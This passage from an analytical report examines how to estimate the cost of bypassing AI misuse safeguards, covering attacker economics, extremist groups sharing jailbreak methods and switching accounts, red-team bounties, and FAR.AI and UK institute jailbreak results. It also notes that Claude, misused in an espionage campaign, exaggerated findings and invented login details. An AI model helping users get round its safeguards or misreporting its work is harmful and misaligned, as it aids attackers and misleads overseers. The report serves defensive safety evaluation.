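where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost in money and time, *q* is the chance of punishment and *F* is how much the punishment would hurt. Take an extortionist who has a 5% chance of collecting $200,000 with the help of an unprotected model. The attack is worth $10,000 to him on average. If it costs $3,000 to mount, and he faces a 2% chance of a punishment he would pay $150,000 to avoid, he comes out $4,000 ahead. A safeguard that adds $5,000 to his costs turns the profit into a loss, although he could easily afford the $5,000.

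He may still attack without the model. If his chance of success on his own is 4%, he makes $2,000 on average, so the model adds only the other $2,000. If a bypass costs more than that, he would lose money by buying it. The safeguard has then made misuse of the model impracticable in the economic sense, but he could still attack without it and send the victim an extortion demand.

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's strength by the cost to break it. A company can estimate that cost by offering a reward for a new flaw and raising it until somebody claims it. The measure is useful because it is in the same unit as the attacker's gain, so the two can be compared, but the gain has to be estimated separately. A cost of $14,000 is a good defence against a person who stands to gain $5,000 but a poor one against a person who stands to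 gain a million.

Many systems that would be easy to break are never attacked. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many have terrible passwords, because online criminals attack in bulk and have to make a profit on average. A criminal who knew the name of someone's dog might be able to get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the accounts would yield. A developer should therefore be slow to treat a year with little misuse as proof of good safeguards, because misusing the model may simply have been unprofitable.

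The limited evidence on ordinary cybercriminals fits this picture. According to CoinGeek, a Cambridge study of underground forums found that members rarely discussed whether AI tools were helping them automate crimes, learn new ones or write malware. Those who could already code used AI assistants much as other programmers do. Yet in August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to extort 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The Cambridge team found no sign of that pattern in the forums. A profile based on the average criminal would miss one who is far more capable.

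Averages are even less useful for weapons that could kill thousands, because a terrorist needs to succeed only once, while a spammer who succeeds once in a million tries may go bankrupt.

### Attackers who want something other than money

The inequality assumes that *V* can be stated in money. For someone who believes that an attack will hasten the end of the world, no realistic cost of a bypass will exceed the value of success, and a person who expects to die in the attack does not fear prison. The developer's argument that misuse is not worth the effort is therefore weak against such people, but the argument that it is beyond their means can still be good, because a committed attacker may lack the money or laboratory skill.

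The inequality also fails for hobbyists, but for a different reason. They want the satisfaction of beating the safeguard, or the reputation for doing so, so *V* does not depend on whether the model's answers are useful for a weapon. Making the safeguard harder to beat may attract more of them. Few hobbyists want to hurt anyone, but one who posts a working jailbreak to impress the others also gives it to people who do. Bug bounties help because they offer money and credit for reporting jailbreaks to the developer instead of posting them.

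Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, is the usual example of a well-funded ideological adversary. US Senate investigators put its assets at about a billion dollars, more than 30,000 times the novice's budget. In March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, in what Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive non-state programme yet uncovered.

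*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examined the difficulties behind these results, drawing on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, but that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's money did not make up for its lack of this practical skill, so a budget is a poor summary of what an adversary can do. It matters more whether an AI model can teach that kind of skill.

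Aum's persistence is harder to explain with the economic test. Each failure should have lowered the cult's estimate of *p* until the programme no longer looked worthwhile, but Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter it. The cult also had chemistry to fall back on. A developer who studied only one route to a biological weapon would have correctly concluded that Aum was unlikely to succeed with it, but would have missed the chemical attack that Aum carried out. This single case from the 1990s can't establish how often such groups arise, but it does show that a profile should not assume an attacker will give up after a few failures.

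States have little to fear from the police and employ experts of their own, but they may still use a commercial model that refuses requests and logs what its users do. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic confidently attributed the group to the Chinese state. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

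The group evidently had more than enough skill, since it had built its own software to run Claude faster than any human team could work. It used the model to save labour. For an adversary like this, getting past the refusals takes little effort compared with the staff time saved, and a safeguard that would exhaust a novice may add a few days of work. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented login details, so people had to check its output. The campaign is weaker evidence about persistence, because Anthropic banned the accounts after an investigation of about ten days and outsiders do not know whether the group went elsewhere. They also have only Anthropic's account of what happened.

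### One finder, many users

In practice, one person can find a bypass and others can copy it. The calculation so far assumes that each attacker pays for his own, so it doesn't hold when a bypass is shared.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreaking techniques on leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest of them would cost an attacker at least $14,200, if one exists. The figure is a statistical lower bound for something the testers did not find, so nobody has actually paid it. Suppose, though, that somebody does find a bypass at that price. If 1,000 people use it, the cost of discovery comes to

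$14,200 / 1,000 = $14.20

each. More generally, if discovery costs *C* and *n* people share the result, each user's cost is *C*/*n* + *d*, where *d* is what it takes to hear about the bypass, obtain it and get it working. No single user has to find the $14,200 worthwhile. If the bypass is worth $100 to each of them, 142 users cover the cost of finding it, and if the finder gives it away the rest pay only *d*.

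A novice with $30,000 could pay the whole $14,200 and have more than half his money left. He would probably still fail to find the bypass, because the estimate is for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and knows how to run them.

A jailbreak that 1,000 people know about will soon reach the developer, who can train the safeguards against it, so *n* is the number of people who use it before it stops working. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants it to keep working has reason to keep it secret or sell it only to a few trusted buyers, and the buyers must worry that the seller is a fraud or a police officer. These obstacles might keep *n* at five rather than 1,000. With five users, the cost is $2,840 each, which would deter the extortionist but not a committed group. Clymer and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by giving the developer's red team a novice's budget to buy jailbreaks online.

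The researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, whose work DW describes, found supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing groups discussing AI in messaging channels. These supporters were sharing prompts and links to conversations, helping each other get the answers they wanted, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Observing these exchanges does not show that the prompts defeated a serious safeguard. Still, a profile that describes the adversary's own skill should also describe the most skilled person likely to help.

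### A refused user can try another model

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that someone whose requests are refused is more likely to try several other models than to give up. The attacker's cost is then the lowest cost of bypassing any model that is good enough for the job. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at least $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

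Those figures are for jailbreaks that work in at least one of five fields, and the results vary greatly by field. In biology, the random search behind the estimates found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. A refused user who moved from Claude to Grok for help with a pathogen would have gained nothing that this search could detect, but one who wanted help with a cyberattack would have gained a lot. A developer who appeals to substitution, or worries about it, should therefore compare models, including open-weight ones, within the field that the claim covers.

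An attacker who tries one model after another takes some risk, because each refused request is another chance to be noticed. But each company sees only the requests made to its own models, so a person refused by four companies may look like a minor nuisance to each of them. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), has proposed a centre where companies and officials with security clearances would pool what they know about such users.

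If every attacker blocked by a careful developer's safeguards switches to a competitor's less protected model, the developer can truthfully say that its own model contributed nothing to the attack, but the public is no safer. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studies terrorists' use of technology, told the *Examiner* that "we are only as strong as the weakest one". That is a little too pessimistic, because if the well-protected models are also much more capable, an attacker who has to settle for another one gets worse help. This benefit to the public shrinks as the poorly protected models become as capable as the others.

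### A group with teachers and spare accounts

Most profiles describe either a lone novice or a state, but Juelich has studied an adversary somewhere between them. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she recounts interviewing former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, in summer 2025 and early 2026. Her study is based on 57 interviews with 27 people. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to improve explosives, identify captured weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

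Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives trained selected commanders of the movement in person, in one case teaching 30 to 50 leaders and fighters at once. The training included how to get around refusals. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that both main factions set up AI units of five to 20 members each. Islamic State contacts supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Most ordinary fighters could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the unit, which sent back answers.

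When a model refused, the users routinely asked their trainers for help, changed accounts or switched to a different model. One commander described the restrictions as manageable. Because the group shared methods, a fighter with no technical skill could benefit from one that someone in another country had worked out. Many of these people might individually meet the definition of a novice, but the group as a whole does not. A test in which isolated novices each fail would not have predicted what the group could do.

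The effort was also long. The Islamic State has reportedly offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, and its support for the Nigerian faction lasted several years. Banning one account does little to hinder such a group, because its AI units manage accounts on several platforms.

Juelich's study relied on what former members remembered and chose to tell her, and some of it sounds like boasting, such as one man's statement that the group had never failed to get an answer. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and she does not claim that any of them would have been impossible without it. Many of the group's questions were general ones that no safeguard is meant to block. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier"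 in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, and thinks it is less likely to produce new kinds of weapon. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI was conventional.

Most of that use also dates from 2024, before the heavily protected releases of 2025, and the companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then. They have test results to support this for biological weapons, but the improvement is less obvious for conventional attacks. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings, when its investigators prompted them. A developer cannot assume that a safeguard built to keep novices away from pathogens will also stop a trained group that wants a better bomb.

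Juelich wants companies to test their models against groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep trying. A developer could arrange this without much difficulty by hiring ten people with no background in AI, giving them a coach who has beaten earlier safeguards, letting them compare notes, and replacing each account as soon as it is banned.

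## Test the safeguards with people who try to break them

A red team is a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, for pay or a prize, and report what happened. Ten novices with a coach would be one kind. The developer can repair any weakness the team finds. If the team fails, the developer will probably cite the failure as a reason to release the model, but it is good evidence only if the same team would probably have broken a weak safeguard.

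### How to set up the test

The testers need to be at least as skilled as the adversary in the claim and anyone that adversary could hire or learn from. They also need a comparable reason to persist. If a developer pays only for success, as many do, the prize has to be large enough that a skilled person will risk weeks of unpaid work. Otherwise the developer should also pay by the hour.

The number of hours each tester works matters, as well as the total. One person who works for 100 hours can learn from what failed in the first 50, while 100 people who work for an hour each will mostly try the same first ideas.

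The testers should know how the defence works, because a real attacker may learn this by trial and error or from a former employee, and a developer cannot rerun the whole test each time a detail leaks. They should make requests that the adversary would need answered. Checking what the model would say with the safeguards off also helps, since nobody can extract knowledge that a model lacks. Biologists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI released in July 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model gave experts meaningful help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and without some of its safeguards it occasionally gave potentially hazardous information.

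Finally, testers should measure how well a jailbroken model performs, because a jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still make the answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this with a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of them correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one kind of jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Testers who only counted successful jailbreaks would rate the two as equally serious.

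### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has published the most detail about tests of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that the company invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to break them, including professors, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. It told them how the defence was designed and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. An AI grader passed an answer if it scored at least half as well for detail as answers from a model trained to refuse nothing.

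About 183 people actively took part and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful person answered six by combining several reports.

The choice of questions strongly affected this result. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. A jailbreak had to work on all ten questions to count as universal, so at most four reports could have qualified. That requirement is reasonable if an attacker would need the answer to the hardest question, but misleading if he could do without it.

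Anthropic described the exercise as more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That averages about 26 hours per active participant, which is a serious effort but very different from one team working for 4,720 hours and learning as it goes. The company paid $95,000, or roughly $20 per hour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives, because an answer needed only half the detail to win the prize.

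The safeguard that withstood human attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But this version had not gone through the thousands of hours of human attacks that the first one had.

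Some faults in the test made the safeguard look worse than it was. The highest-scoring reports often gained points by exploiting the automatic grader, and Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers were much less useful than the scores implied. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The researchers reasonably did not blame the classifier, but an attacker would still have got the answers, so anyone making a claim about the whole product has to count such errors.

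More testing did break the original design. When Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran bounties against their version of it, participants found 13 "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail the unrestricted model gave. Four of these worked on all eight questions. They took an average of 27 hours each by the finders' estimates, about as long as the average participant had spent in the first bounty.

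The company then tested three successors. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question. The two-stage system saves money by sending only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. The production system also uses signals from inside the model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk per million attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
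|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production system withstood about 1,736 hours of work while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so the people who attacked it were at least attacking something Anthropic could sell. The falling rates look like steady progress, but the counts are small. If the production system had been no better than the original design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been

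e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

By the same reasoning, the chance of finding no jailbreak that answered all eight questions would have been about 32%. The calculation wrongly treats attempts as independent. It also does not account for the higher top prize of $35,000 or the practice questions and grading criteria Anthropic gave the attackers, changes that probably helped them. The production system is probably stronger than the original, and it also did well against a collection of past jailbreaks, but the bounty alone is weak evidence of how much stronger it is.

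The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system is even less reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though this took automated tools and substantial effort. More than half a million attempts had missed them. The paper reports no similar expert attack on the production system, so that system's count of zero could also reflect who tested it.

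### What the UK institute's experts have found

The UK AI Security Institute uses a small team of specialists who build attacks for the particular system they are testing. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes the routine his team has followed with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is to find attacks, report them and work with the company to fix them.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the best evidence that safeguards have become harder to break. The institute compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. The improvement applied to certain kinds of malicious request and varied between companies, so other models released at the same time may not have been as hard to break. The effort needed for the later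 model also depends on the starting point. If the earlier jailbreak took ten minutes, one needing 40 times as long would still take less than seven hours.

The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard becomes a less stable measure once experts build tools to automate their attacks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool may take months to develop, but the next jailbreak may then take very little expert time. A red team should report the time it spent building its tools separately from the time it spent using them.

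In spring 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had been set up incorrectly. Although the test measured the earlier safeguards well, the public had no outside measurement of the updated ones.

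### Why two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol disagree

In July 2026, two organisations' results for GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. On 29 July, FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal jailbreaks, in cyber or any other field.

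The institute's experts had far more information than a customer would. They could read the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforced, the reasoning of the AI monitor that judged their requests, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Some of their jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and did not seem to reduce its performance on public tests. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

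OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this bad news about its own product. But its one-paragraph account leaves out the number of rounds, the hours in each and the share of requests that the jailbreaks unlocked. The institute had listed no separate post on these safeguards by 25 November.

FAR.AI's search was broader but shallower. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says the 1,500 attacks were combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI made 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the other 500. It tested four companies' models under identical conditions, which makes the comparison fair but leaves little room to study one system and exploit its particular weaknesses. FAR.AI describes its standard as deliberately modest and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

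In FAR.AI's tests of a weaker model, xAI's Grok 4.5, the 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the 500 expert-guided ones produced 385, so expert guidance raised the success rate from about 6% to 77%. FAR.AI's experts could only combine known techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones and adjust them after each failure.

OpenAI's own search points the same way. It spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, looking for universal jailbreaks automatically. On one chip that would have taken 80 years. To grade the best jailbreak it found, OpenAI counted how many of a set of cybersecurity tasks an attacker could complete with it:

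| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, and the safeguards stopped most uses of the jailbreak even before the fixes. These results are much more informative than a report that OpenAI had found a jailbreak and fixed it. But the final figure of zero applies only to that attack, and the institute found others using far less computing.

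The two organisations may also have counted universal jailbreaks differently. FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. OpenAI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across many different requests without redesign, and its commercial testers first had to show only that an attack worked on multiple examples. A jailbreak that worked on 60% of requests could therefore count under OpenAI's definition but not FAR.AI's. This difference probably explains little of the disagreement, because a jailbreak that can keep a model complying throughout a long cyberattack is serious by either standard. The fixes may explain more, because FAR.AI published almost three weeks after the launch and may have tested a system that no longer had the weaknesses the institute reported.

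Both results can therefore be right. An attacker who copies tricks from the internet would probably have failed against GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but a specialist team with inside information could succeed in hours. OpenAI's aim of "considerable time and effort" concerns attackers between these cases, since most skilled attackers will lack the institute's inside information but won't be limited to published techniques as FAR.AI was. The institute could test this by giving equally good experts ordinary accounts, letting OpenAI ban them as usual, and recording how long they take to break the safeguards.

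### Repeated attempts wear safeguards down

A single request is a poor test of whether a safeguard can stop a determined user. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a public tracker with 17 tests of leading models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Testers therefore have to record how the failure rate changes with the number of attempts.

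Gray Swan does something close to this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. Its tracker shows how often an attacker takes control within 15 attempts. The figure was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. Prompt injection is a different threat from misuse by the model's own user, but this format suits both because it includes the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It published a result in which Nvidia's model came last even though it is developing new tests with Nvidia.

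*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives each conversation a single score. In its chemical and biological tests, an AI attacker makes five requests and chooses each new one according to whether the model has refused, partly complied or fully complied. If the model refuses early, the attacker continues, to test whether the refusal lasts. The cyber tests use three requests in a fixed order, regardless of the model's replies, so they imitate a human attacker less closely.

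Even five requests are few compared with a real project. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. This can favour the defender if each exchange needs a new jailbreak, but it favours the attacker if one jailbreak keeps working for the whole project. Testers should continue after their first success to find out how much of a long task they can finish.

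### One success proves more than many failures

A single working universal jailbreak refutes a developer's claim that none exists. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, however many there are, because the next attempt may use an idea nobody has tried.

Failures can still set a limit on how often attacks of a particular kind succeed. Suppose that 0.2% of the attacks FAR.AI might have generated would have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attacks were independent, the chance that all 1,500 would fail is

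(1 − 0.002)^1500 ≈ 0.05.

FAR.AI can therefore be fairly confident that the true success rate for its own mixture of attacks is below 0.2%. This limit does not apply to attacks designed by others, as the institute's results show. It is also consistent with a few successes among the many combinations FAR.AI did not try, and an attacker needs only one.

A result of zero successful attacks may also depend on a condition that an attacker can change. *The Same Zero* (2026) gives an example involving AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answering questions. One defence allowed an agent to act only if sufficiently trusted records supported the action. No attack succeeded while the records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when researchers forged 10% of the confirmations in them. The original result was accurate, but it applied only to attackers who could not forge a record. A developer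 that reports zero successful attacks should list such conditions, and its red team should try to break them.

Some researchers prove limits on what any filter can do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) includes a theorem about infinitely many errors, but cautions that the theorem does not determine how likely an attack is to succeed or what it would cost. A safeguard could make infinitely many errors in theory and still be too expensive for a novice to defeat. Testing is therefore still useful, although the paper also warns that a detector's past successes are not enough to show that it will catch forms of deception nobody anticipated.

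The asymmetry is weaker for claims about novices, because an expert's success refutes such a claim only if novices can obtain the method. Failed attempts are stronger evidence for the safeguards when they come from teams that work in different ways, because such teams are less likely to miss the same weakness. Ten more bounties with the same rules and participants would add less evidence than one attempt by specialists with their own tools.

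### How a red team can flatter a safeguard

A developer that announces "our red team found no universal jailbreak" may have run a good test. Any of the following would make its safeguards look stronger than they are:

- The testers had less skill than the adversary, or too little to gain from a long search.
- The announcement gives total hours but not hours per person, so 200 people who each tried for a day look like one team that worked for most of a year.
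- The testers attacked a stricter version than customers use, or the developer has changed the safeguards since.
- The developer excluded breaches caused by faulty software around the classifier.
- The test replayed old jailbreaks, some of which the developer had used to train the safeguards.
- Testers could not see why an attempt had failed, although a patient attacker might have worked it out.
- One very hard question kept every jailbreak below the bar for "universal", and the developer did not report how many came close.
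- An automatic grader missed harmful answers, and nobody checked a sample by hand.
- Each tester worked alone or gave up after a few refusals.
- The model could not have answered the questions even without safeguards.
- The developer patched one jailbreak, showed that it no longer worked, and presented this as protection against similar ones.
- The developer ran several rounds and published only the last.

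## Estimate what a bypass costs in money

A developer who claims that a bypass is beyond a novice with $5,000 needs to know roughly what the bypass would cost. Most red teams report successes, failures and hours, but FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard gives dollar figures. FAR.AI has published the formula behind some of them, so outsiders can check what those figures depend on.

### How FAR.AI searched

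Timm and colleagues built their 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques, which an attacker could combine in more than 100 million ways. One experienced red-teamer chose the 500 expert-guided combinations, and a program drew the rest at random. Each combination was a candidate that might or might not prove to be a universal jailbreak.

In the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, the team tested the candidates on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. It used 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with little innocent use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team screened the candidates first. It tried each one on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked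 on fewer than half. It then tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, and those that passed on all 72. A candidate had to work on at least 75% of the 72 to count as universal for that model and field.

### From attempts to dollars

The formula describes an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. His expected cost is

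price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The price per attempt is what the company charges to process one request and its answer. It depends on the company's rates and on how much text the model reads and writes.

The attempts per candidate depend on how sure the attacker wants to be. He screens each candidate on eight requests and gives it a longer test only if at least four work. Timm and colleagues assume that he accepts a 5% chance of approving a candidate whose true success rate is only 75%, and wants an 80% chance of approving one whose true rate is 85%. The standard statistical values for those two error rates are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of attempts he needs is

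((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. The choice of 85% matters a great deal. If he wanted the same chance of approving a candidate with a true rate of 80%, he would need 441 attempts, and his costs would roughly quadruple. The longer test reuses the eight screening attempts, so if a share *s* of candidates pass the screen, the average candidate takes 8 + 95*s* attempts.

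The number of candidates tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 100 works, the attacker will go through about 100 on average. With invented numbers for the rest, suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and the correction for near-duplicates is 2. The estimate is then

$0.03 × 17.5 × 100 × 2 = $105.

The correction, which raises the estimate when the successful candidates are variations on one idea, is the least convincing part of the formula. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tries candidates at random will find a working one equally soon, on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Similarity matters more once the developer responds, because a single fix may stop all ten.

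The formula may also overestimate the attacker's cost by including the cost of more certainty than he wants. Someone with five questions can stop when he has five answers, and doesn't need to know whether the jailbreak would work on 75% of a long list of questions.

### What the $58 figure means

FAR.AI's best-known figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the average cost per universal jailbreak found by its random search. They imply that the whole search cost about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The formula separately estimates the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak in one chosen field.

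| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak, all fields | $58 | $278 | Above $14,200 |
| Cost of one jailbreak in a chosen field, with screening | $102–206 | $307–581 | Above $14,200 |
| The same, without screening | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | Above $14,200 |

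The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the random search found nothing.

The two measures can differ widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 for Grok in cyber, its weakest field by that measure. The formula gives $206 for the same model and field, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four fields where the search succeeded. The formula discounts near-duplicates and jailbreaks that barely reach 75%, so perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were one or the other. Few attackers want 63 jailbreaks, so a developer comparing the cost of a bypass with an adversary's budget should use the estimate for one jailbreak in the relevant field.

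FAR.AI's announcement also wrongly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every field. Neither of the team's searches found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of those from the random search worked in only one field. Antipov (2026), in *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов*, went further and gave $58 as the price of instructions for a nuclear bomb. One jailbreak for Grok in the radiological and nuclear field costs $136 by the formula. More importantly, FAR.AI checked whether the answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct, so wrong answers could have counted as successes.

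### What a search that finds nothing can show

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had no successes to divide by, so it used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share *p* of all possible candidates would work, the chance that *n* random ones all fail is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If all *n* fail, one can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. For 1,000 candidates the limit is 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average. FAR.AI used that number to calculate the $14,200 figure.

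The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost to an attacker, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the true rate were exactly 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would find a universal jailbreak within their first 100 candidates and spend less than a third of that amount.

The limit also leaves out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does. FAR.AI did not try them because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The UK institute's success against GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this. The limit doesn't cover narrower jailbreaks either. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, days after Claude Fable 5 launched,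 the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak.

No standard multiplier can convert a success rate for fixed attacks into one for adaptive attacks. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with single requests and then with conversations in which the attacker adjusted to the replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that success rates against Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%, while those against GPT-5.4 rose to nearly 25%. Attacks on some models succeeded less often in the longer conversations. Cisco (2026) found changes ranging from a fall of 35 percentage points for an Amazon model to a rise of 55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

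The rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is more plausible for a program choosing at random than for people. The programmer Simon Willison describes a challenge in which 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to try to make it reveal secrets, and none succeeded. The rule would put the success rate below 0.05%. But each person made only three attempts on average, and many of them probably had the same ideas, so the true upper limit is higher.

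### Why the $14,200 never varies

FAR.AI reports the same floor for all twelve combinations of model and field in which the random search found nothing: all five fields for Claude and for GPT, and biology for Grok and Gemini. This is odd because the formula's first factor, the price per attempt, differs between models. Timm and colleagues don't explain why the floor is the same.

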